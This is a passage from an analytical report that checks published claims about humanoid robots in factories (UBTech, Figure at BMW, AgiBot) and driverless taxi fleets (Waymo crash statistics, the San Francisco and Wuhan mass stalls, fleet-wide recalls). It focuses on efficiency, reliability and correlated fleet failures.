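GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Depending on the contract, Apptronik could bear part of the cost when a robot stands idle or needs help, which would give it a strong reason to reduce interventions. GXO also has a reason to count interventions, because its staff would often have to restart the robots. The trials could therefore produce failure rates measured by the customer, which are rare for warehouse robots. A foundation model may or may not assign work to the 1,000 robots, and the planned tests of picking and packing could succeed without one in that role.

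## Company reports from factories

In March 2025, the Chinese robot maker UBTech brought together dozens of its Walker S1 humanoid robots at a car factory in Ningbo owned by Zeekr, an electric-car brand of the Geely group. UBTech says a foundation model can divide the work among the robots. If it did so in Ningbo, a foundation model coordinated a large group of robots in a real factory.

### UBTech's design for Zeekr

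UBTech's system, BrainNet, has two levels, according to Newsgd's *UBTECH's humanoid robots power swarm intelligence at ZEEKR*, which is based on the company's press release. A large reasoning model that accepts images as well as text, the "super brain", breaks a production job into tasks and schedules them. Smaller models, the "sub-brain", handle perception and skills. Hu and Cheng (2025) add in *Humanoid robots clock in for work* that the robots rely on a cloud-based model to divide up the work when crates of different sizes arrive.

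Suppose one large crate and two small ones arrive. The central model might send two robots to the large crate and one to each small crate. The smaller models would then control each robot's steps, posture and grip.

Jiao Jichao, who heads UBTech's research institute, said that once one robot has learned a task, the whole fleet can instantly copy it (Ma, 2025, *Humanoids in factories share knowledge as they learn*). This would save a lot of training but would not by itself coordinate the robots.

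UBTech's video shows Walker S1 robots sorting, carrying and assembling parts. In one test, two of them walked to a crate, lifted it together and carried it along a route they had planned, avoiding other robots. They had to coordinate because the crate would tip if one lifted too early. The video doesn't show whether the reasoning model or an engineer assigned the job. UBTech's release gives no success rate, throughput or number of interventions, and the company says the reasoning model is still under development.

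UBTech called the exercise a training program, but Hu and Cheng reported in People's Daily that a full fleet had started "operational deployment" at the plant. Later reports from the factory support UBTech's more modest description.

### Efficiency compared with people

UBTech's first trial at Zeekr was in July 2024. For 21 days an earlier model, the Walker S Lite, moved materials, for example by lifting loads onto an automated vehicle (Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH's new humanoid robot on duty at Zeekr factory* (2024)). It was slow, needed QR codes to find its way and was only about 20% as efficient as a human worker. Ma reports that its successor, the Walker S1, was 25% faster, which would have raised that figure to about 25% if nothing else had changed. UBTech also says that the S1 doubled its efficiency at a BYD car plant, but does not give the starting level.

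In January 2026, UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times that the newer Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. The Irish Times carried the article as *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027. Tam said a person still had to change the robot's hand for different tasks.

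Robots can make up for low speed by working longer. At 80% of human speed, a robot does eight hours of human work in ten hours, and at 50% it needs 16. At 30% it needs almost 27, so it cannot match one worker's daily shift even if it runs 24 hours a day. Jiao went further, telling the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in August 2026 that a robot's total output in the same eight hours can gradually catch up with a person's because it does not tire. At half speed, this would be true only if the person lost half the shift to breaks and fatigue.

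### After the training at Zeekr

More than a year later, there is little sign that humanoids do regular production work at the Zeekr plant. A Chinese reporter visited and found no humanoids there, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026). They had gone back to the laboratory for adjustments after a period of training in the factory. The article does not name their maker. In August 2026, Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles "handle all key tasks on the active assembly line". SigmaLive reprinted the Reuters investigation as *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*.

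Sales have grown much faster than the published evidence. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 and 921 in the first half of 2026, according to SigmaLive and KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). Revenue from these robots and related services was 590 million yuan in that half, or about $95,000 per robot. The company aims to produce 10,000 in 2026.

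Many of the buyers are public bodies that want to train robots, so a sale does not mean that a robot works on a production line. The regional government of Guangxi, for example, awarded UBTech an $18 million contract to equip a centre in Liuzhou, where people guide more than 100 humanoids through simple tasks to collect training data. The contracts UBTech won with state-owned enterprises in the last quarter of 2025 were worth at least $123 million, slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year.

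One private customer, Airbus, described its work with UBTech as "a very early concept testing phase". The China research institute MERICS found in *UBTech* that UBTech's partnerships with large technology firms had not gone beyond pilots and concept tests. The orders therefore show that customers want to try the robots, but do not yet show that the robots save them money.

Coordination is also still under development. KrASIA reports that UBTech is working on BrainNet 2.0 and a related system, Co-Agent, and wants to move from testing single tasks to using several robots together on production lines. In November 2026 the company presented the Walker S3, with an updated system that lets several robots divide and synchronise tasks (TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026)). The launch report included no factory results.

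Jiao told Yicai that nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous, reliable and long-running robots on a large scale. He also said that factories need several robots working together, along with automated vehicles and a connection to the customer's production software. The Zeekr training was meant to address this need. UBTech could have run a useful comparison there by having the same robots do the same jobs under its reasoning model and under ordinary scheduling software, and counting finished crates and interventions.

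### Figure's 30,000 cars at BMW

Figure's work for BMW involved far fewer robots but produced more quantitative results. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 humanoid took three sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. It had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres.

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars during an 11-month deployment. BMW Group repeats these totals but gives the period as ten months. The Miami Herald's *BMW doubles down on humanoid robots after a U.S. test run* gives the number of robots as two.

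The number of parts fits the number of cars, because 90,000 parts make 30,000 sets of three, or one set per car. The running time is harder to explain:

1,250 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 30,000 sets = 150 seconds per set

BMW's line required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. At that pace, 30,000 sets would take 700 of the roughly 1,250 running hours, so about 550 hours, or 44%, were spent on something else.

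The robot may often have waited for the line, which did not necessarily need a new set every 84 seconds. It may have been slower in the early months, or the total hours may include practice, stoppages and failed attempts. The two robots' hours may also overlap. If both had always been switched on while only one worked, the station would have run for 625 hours, or 75 seconds per set. That is faster than the required cycle, but a partial overlap could explain some of the gap. There is no basis in the published figures for preferring any of these explanations.

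The reported hours also don't fill the reported period. Figure and BMW both describe ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. This fits the "six months of daily runtime" that Figure mentions elsewhere in its post, but full shifts cannot have run for all ten or eleven months.

Figure also set two reliability targets. The robot had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and it should never need a person to pause or reset it. Figure does not publish results for either. The Miami Herald, citing Figure, reports that the robots met the accuracy and cycle-time targets, but the company's post gives these only as a target and a requirement.

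A robot could also meet the target of 99% accuracy and still miss the target of zero interventions per shift. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so at 99% accuracy the robot could load four sets wrongly. It would have to notice and correct those errors itself to avoid an intervention. Figure writes that it logged every intervention, which means it could publish the number.

### The dispute over the "fleet"

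In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the company had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours (Del Rey, 2025).

The work moved into live production in March, still with one robot doing one task. A video Adcock posted soon afterwards showed one robot loading parts while a second stood idle beside it. BMW referred questions about the discrepancy to Adcock, and neither he nor Figure responded to Fortune's requests for comment.

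BMW's own statement confirms that a Figure robot did real production work for months, which is more than many humanoids have done, but it does not support the claim of a fleet in February. BMW also places the deployment in 2025, so an 11-month period must have begun by early February, when, according to its spokesman, the robot was still practising. The ten or eleven months therefore probably include some of that practice.

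BMW calls the pilot a success that showed "measurable added value", but has not published the measurements. The company also has an incentive to present the project well, because it wants to attract technology partners. Still, its decision to continue is some evidence that the results were good enough to justify further tests.

### Sorting parts in Spartanburg and batteries in Leipzig

In the next Spartanburg project, the newer Figure 03 picks unsorted parts from large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated train or transport robot then takes the trolley to the line (Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*). This is harder than the welding job, because parts shift in transit and the robot has to adapt its grip and footing each time.

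Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that Figure 03 runs the vision-language-action model Helix 02. The robot works for four to five hours on a charge, and another can take over while it recharges. This handover requires little coordination, because a timer or battery alarm would be enough to trigger it. BMW told the magazine that it was still validating the application and gave no target for the number of robots.

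BMW is testing AEON, a wheeled humanoid robot from the technology company Hexagon, at its Leipzig plant. BMW assessed the robot on paper and in the laboratory, then tried it briefly in the plant in December 2025. It planned another test from April 2026 and a pilot from that summer. AEON is to help assemble high-voltage batteries and make components, using different grippers or scanning tools for different jobs. According to the Miami Herald, the goal is to have two robots in full production work by the end of 2026.

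BMW has published the stages of the Leipzig trial but no cycle times or failure rates. AEON would have an advantage over a fixed arm if it can switch between tasks without long preparation. Useful results would therefore include how long each switch takes and how fast the robot works afterwards.

### AgiBot's tablets

The Shanghai company AgiBot has published more about reliability than UBTech or Figure. Its G2 robots work at a Nanchang factory of Longcheer, which makes tablets and other devices for well-known brands. A robot picks a tablet off a conveyor, places it in a testing machine, then removes it and sorts it by test result.

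The companies announced the deployment in April 2026 and livestreamed it twice, for eight hours that month and over six days in June. The published figures vary.

| Date and source | Success rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| April, AGIBOT (2026), the company's own site | Over 99% | Over 140 hours, cumulative |
| April, version of the release distributed by AAP | Over 99.9% | Over 140 hours, cumulative |
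| April, CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) | No errors in 2,283 tasks | 8 hours |
| April, Yi, in *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably* | Above 99.5% | Over 8 hours |
| June, Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* | 99.99% | Six days, 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. |

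AgiBot reports about 3,000 tablets per shift. At that volume, a 99% success rate would mean 30 failures a shift, and 99.9% would mean three. CnTechPost and Yi appear to describe the same eight hours, but a 99.5% success rate would allow 11 failures in 2,283 tasks. They may have counted different things as errors.

AgiBot's figure of 140 hours is a running total, not a claim of continuous operation. In July, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026) gave a cumulative total of more than 64 hours, close to the 66 hours of the June livestream (six days of 11 hours). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the June test as running around the clock, which conflicts with the working hours Zhang reports.

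### Whether 310 tablets an hour is possible

AgiBot reports a top output of 310 tablets an hour and a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds. With a 19-second cycle, a robot that finishes one tablet before starting the next could handle at most 189 an hour. To reach 310, it would have to complete one every 11.6 seconds.

Both figures can be right if the robot works on two tablets at once, for example by loading one testing machine while another is running. The figure of 310 might instead be the combined output of several robots, but Yi attributes it to a single one. The April livestream gives some support for a high rate, because 2,283 tasks in eight hours is about 285 tablets an hour if each task is one tablet. If loading and unloading count as separate tasks, the robot handled only about 143 tablets an hour.

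In June, the robots inspected more than 17,000 tablets in about 66 hours, or roughly 258 an hour. The Shanghai government mentions eight robots in its account. If all eight shared the work equally, each handled about 32 tablets an hour, a tenth of the claimed top speed. The tablet count may cover only some of the robots, or the line may have delivered tablets more slowly than the robots could handle them.

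### One failure in public

The June livestream is still the best evidence of reliability from any of these factories, because it includes a failure. Early on, a robot lost its connection to the testing equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and resumed work after about two minutes.

If those two tablets were the only failures among 17,000, the success rate was indeed 99.99%. So few failures would be unlikely if the true failure rate under these conditions were above about 0.04%.

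But the robots had been doing this task since December 2025, first on a secondary production line and from March on the main one. Engineers had fixed about 60 problems, including sensor errors that caused robots to collide and software mismatches that lost commands. The result therefore shows how well the robots do one familiar job after months of work by a joint team. AgiBot also reports downtime of less than 4%, which could mean up to 26 minutes in an 11-hour shift. The success rate does not include this downtime.

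Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics department, said in April that the deployment had met all its key targets. In June, however, he told Zhang that matching the pace of human workers with very high reliability was "the key problem we still need to solve". Engineers still have to train the robots for each new task. Li also said that dozens of people work on the same production line, so a single faulty robot can hold up all of them.

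AgiBot planned to have 100 robots doing such work by the third quarter of 2026. In July, Leitech (2026) reported that eight had been running at Longcheer for 105 days, but also reported in the same article that four were running stably. The first robot took four months to integrate and the second took a week, so expansion could be quick if later robots do the same job.

### Which robots a foundation model coordinates

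| Case | Foundation model in the loop? | More than one robot? | Does the model coordinate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech at Zeekr | Claimed, but still in development | Yes, dozens | Claimed, not measured |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Not stated in the results | Two, apparently one working at a time | No sign of it |
| Figure 03 at BMW | Yes | Two can take turns | No sign of it |
| AEON in Leipzig | Not stated | Two planned | No sign of it |
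| AgiBot at Longcheer | Unclear | Yes, four or eight | Not shown |

AgiBot credits its results to simulation, reinforcement learning and AI on the robot, but does not name a foundation model that makes the decisions. Yi reports that the robot exchanges data with the factory's manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks and controls production. When the robot that lost its connection moved to another station, either that system or the robot must have chosen it, but it is unclear from the published accounts which one did.

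### How the robots compare with people

Most estimates of humanoids' efficiency come from their makers, and even these are usually well below the human level.

| Date | Robot and task | Share of human efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | UBTech Walker S Lite, moving materials at Zeekr | About 20% |
| January 2026 | UBTech Walker S2, certain tasks such as stacking boxes | 30 to 50% |
| April 2026 | Humanoids at the Liuzhou training centre, simple tasks | 20% |
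| June 2026 | Prototype by the sewing company Aitu, loading fabric | 20 to 30% |
| July 2026 | AgiBot G2, testing tablets at Longcheer | 80 to 90% |

A staff member gave Reuters the Liuzhou figure, and the companies reported the others. None of the reports defines efficiency precisely, so it could mean the speed of a single movement or the output of a whole shift, with or without the time people spend helping.

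Leitech reports that AgiBot's G2 robot reaches 80 to 90% of human efficiency, while Yi writes that its 310 tablets an hour match two human stations. If each station has one worker, the robot would be twice as fast as a person by Yi's account but slower than a person by Leitech's.

Robots are faster than people at some narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a G2 robot that cuts screw threads into aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per part and the robot as little as 12.9, which would raise output by 40%. That figure compares the robot's best time with a worker's typical time.

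Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu's robots succeed in 97% of attempts to separate pieces of fabric, for one type of garment and cloth, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard, so about one piece in twenty fails at one of the two stages. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that the robots perform single steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people. He expects coordinated work across several tasks to spread only between 2028 and 2030.

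### Cheaper machines for the same jobs

A factory that wants to automate a job can also buy a conventional robot arm. Rachel Tan, who heads an association of robot companies in Shenzhen, told Reuters that arms usually beat humanoids on uptime and reliability, the measures factory managers care about. China also made far more industrial robots than humanoids in 2025, 556,000 compared with 12,800, according to MERICS.

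The better argument for humanoids is flexibility. When the product changes, a robot arm often needs new tools and programming, which can take days. AgiBot says its robot needs no custom tools and at most four hours of retraining. For a factory that changes models every few weeks, quick retraining could matter more than speed. But researchers and executives told Reuters that the models behind such robots often fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes, and a flexible robot has to handle those changes. AgiBot has not published a comparison of its robot with an arm on the same line, including the time lost to changeovers.

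Humanoid robots also cost more than they save so far, by Leitech's estimate. One humanoid in an electronics factory replaces two workers and saves about 140,000 yuan a year in wages, but costs 180,000 yuan a year in depreciation and maintenance. Leitech describes this as a longer payback period than for an industrial arm, but at these figures the robot would lose about 40,000 yuan a year and never pay for itself.

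Aitu is more optimistic and expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. A robot working 24 hours a day at 25% of human speed would do three quarters of one worker's eight-hour shift. At the 70,000 yuan per worker in Leitech's estimate, that would save about 79,000 yuan, or roughly $12,000, in 18 months, which would have to cover the robot and its upkeep. For comparison, the average price of Kuavo, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese maker Leju, was about $46,000 in 2025.

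## Public records of driverless vehicle fleets

US companies that run driverless taxis have to report their crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check their safety claims in a way they can't for the robots at BMW or Longcheer. The best-documented operator is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

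### What the model does in a Waymo car

Waymo's driving software is built around a foundation model, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Gravell's summary of that post, *Waymo AI*, explains that the full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo trains smaller models to copy it, and a separate program checks the output of the model that drives the car. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) describes a fast part, which combines sensor data for immediate control, and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, which might include a lane blocked by fire hoses.

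Waymo uses a foundation model in its cars' decision-making and has thousands of vehicles on the road. The company describes the model as a way for a car to understand its surroundings and anticipate what happens next, not as a way to dispatch the fleet. That task would be the same if only one Waymo were on the road. The cars share software and remote staff, but they don't negotiate with each other as the simulated cars in CoLMDriver do.

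Tesla's cars use a single end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands. Whether it counts as a foundation model depends on how broadly it was trained. There is no sign that it coordinates cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, criticised competitors' reliance on such systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He argued that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake, though he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

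Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service in China, announced a driving foundation model in 2024. In November 2026 it presented Apollo World, which Gasgoo, a car industry news site, describes as a world model "designed to let AI train AI". By that description, Apollo World is a training tool. There is no sign that a model coordinates Baidu's cars either.

The crash records are evidence of how reliably individual cars drive with a foundation model on board. They are also the only large public record of what happens when thousands of machines run the same software.

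### Crashes per million miles

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark on a web page, using the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The benchmark comes from police reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate it uses for comparison in two ways. It raises the injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

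| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85 to −99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79 to −85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77 to −85% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the approximate number of Waymo crashes, with the human benchmark taken as exact. The first range is the widest because Waymo's figures imply only about three serious-injury crashes, whereas average human drivers would have had about 58. All counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

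Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, but the method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the data. Their latest peer-reviewed paper covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the researchers found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

None of these figures measures the foundation model's effect separately. Waymo pools all its driverless miles across many versions of its software and hardware and does not compare the versions.

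### A count by an outside institute

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It reviews every crash report that driverless-car companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many companies had filed several reports on the same crash, so the 1,692 records covered 977 incidents. The study then excludes incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm touching the car.

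The remaining 736 incidents still included many scratches. Human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, but driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted the 159 incidents for which they answered "yes" or "maybe", 64 of which involved a Waymo without a driver.

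Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then. In the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, people had driven about 222 billion miles and been involved in 900,509 police-recorded crashes.

Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

People: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06 crashes per million miles

Ratio: 1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 0.32, or 68% fewer

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of 64 crashes, which has a standard error of about √64 = 8, or one eighth. Calculated on the usual logarithmic scale, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is 0.25 to 0.40, the same as in the study. Waymo's true crash rate was thus probably 60 to 75% lower than the human rate. More Waymo miles would narrow this range far more than billions of additional human miles.

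Results for single cities are less certain. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and the same calculation gives a range of 4% to 56% lower. In Austin the crash rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice in 50 million miles, 91% below the human rate. Other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often, but that result could be due to chance. Three crashes with cyclists were too few to show any difference, but Waymo's newer data has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

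### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data do not depend on what people report to the police. They also reflect who was responsible for a crash, because someone who runs into a stationary Waymo usually has no claim against the company.

The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. In the first study, over 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent and there were no injury claims. Zero injury claims over that distance is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles. In the second study, over 25 million miles, there were 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo reports that all the differences in the second study were statistically significant.

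Swiss Re has good reason to get such numbers right because its business is pricing risk, but it carried out the studies with Waymo. Three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's own crash papers, and Waymo still lists the second study as under peer review.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Critics argue that the average driver is a weak standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. Waymo replies that its benchmark measures what happens when its cars join existing traffic, including drunk drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate from public records. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and add that a fleet is not "safe" merely because its crash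 rate is lower than that of human drivers.

The size of the benchmark matters more than this debate suggests. Waymo's injury benchmark is 3.77 crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues counted 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS study covered the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use.

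Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 is below even the lower IIHS benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark used. Against the IIHS figure, the reduction is 55% instead of 82%. This comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people would not have reported and its cars drive in difficult areas.

Empty cars are another source of bias. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags are down about as much as injury crashes.

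Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Even a total of two over that distance would not be clearly lower, since at the human rate there would be two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo does not yet report deaths as a separate category and agrees that it has too few miles for a statistical test.

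Safer cars could also lead to more driving, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. Waymo answers that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, which seems to understate its case. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate, injury crashes would increase only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human mile.

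The limits on where the cars drive are harder to correct for. Analysts object that Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo concedes that its data includes no appreciable snow and is not adjusted for the time of day. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

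### The San Francisco power cut

These rates cover only crashes, so they leave out incidents such as a car stopping in the road and blocking an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The times in the table come from Waymo's (2026) January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

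| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights fail, but Waymo's cars have few problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Cars' requests for help far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and tells cars to park or return |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

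Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that the requests created a backlog.

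Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. Hardly any car has to wait at 30 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has refused to disclose how many remote workers it has per car. Waiting cars also block traffic, which can cause other cars to need help too.

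During the outage, Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that not all of these stops were related to dark traffic signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

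Three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo's filing mentions only two cases in which emergency crews had to move its cars.

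Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the driving, since each car did what its designers intended. The system failed because hundreds of cars did it at once.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they ask for confirmation less often. An internal alarm now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Both changes address power outages. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should also demand proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could also cut the radio links, which would leave remote workers unable to answer the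 cars' requests.

Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Foundation-model multi-agent systems are supposed to solve this kind of coordination problem, but Waymo has not reported using its foundation model to decide which cars to move first.

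### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Three months later, Baidu's fleet had a similar failure without a power cut. Police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

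Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but getting out meant stepping into heavy traffic. TechNode (2026) reports that emergency buttons in the cars failed, customer hotlines were busy and other vehicles ran into the stopped cars. But at least one passenger reached customer service within seconds through the emergency button.

The police reported a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, says the cars stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform. According to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese finance site, Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

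Apollo Go stopped serving Wuhan the next day and returned only in August, in outlying districts with simpler traffic. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, which affected other companies too. According to the Ifeng commentary, a draft national standard completed in June requires a car to use its own computer to handle a lost connection or failed remote help.

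Stopping is sensible when a single car's software cannot handle a situation, but a hundred cars stopping at once on a city's ring roads cause jams and collisions. A company can find this problem only by testing the fleet as a whole, for example by cutting the connection to many simulated cars at the same time.

### Recalls of every car at once

Cars that share software usually share its faults. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, almost its entire US fleet. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs announcing closed ramps. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, or about one for every 300 cars. But according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), NHTSA found the fault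 in every recalled vehicle; the cars without incidents had not met the situation that triggered it.

In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet twice on the same day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number at 4,488 cars. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department cited three cars that drove into construction zones and one that tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

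Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury involving the closed lanes, and that it was still developing a remedy. But the fault closely resembles the one in the June recall, so the measures Waymo took then evidently did not solve the problem. The crash comparisons leave out these incidents because they cover only surface streets and count only crashes, even though the incidents could put construction workers at risk.

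### Why a hundred cars do not fail independently

If each car in a fleet of 100 has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day, an average of one car gets stuck per day. If the cars fail independently, as with flat tyres, some days have no failures and others have two or three, but the probability of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose the cars get stuck only when their shared cloud service fails, which happens on one day in a hundred and stops all 100 of them. The average is still one stuck car per day, but the cars all get stuck on the same day, which engineers call correlated failure. A tow truck and two workers could handle the first fleet, but the second would need help from the police, as in Wuhan.

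A crash rate per mile is an average, so it cannot distinguish between these two fleets. It would have been much the same before and after the San Francisco power cut. Correlation also affects the confidence intervals given earlier, which assume that crashes happen independently. If a software update makes every car worse at judging left turns, the whole fleet's crash rate rises overnight, and 271 million miles driven with older versions are a poor guide to how the new one will perform.

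Human drivers also make correlated mistakes, such as braking too late on the first icy morning of winter. But one driver being drunk does not impair the others, and human drivers do not all wait for the same office to tell them whether they can cross a junction.

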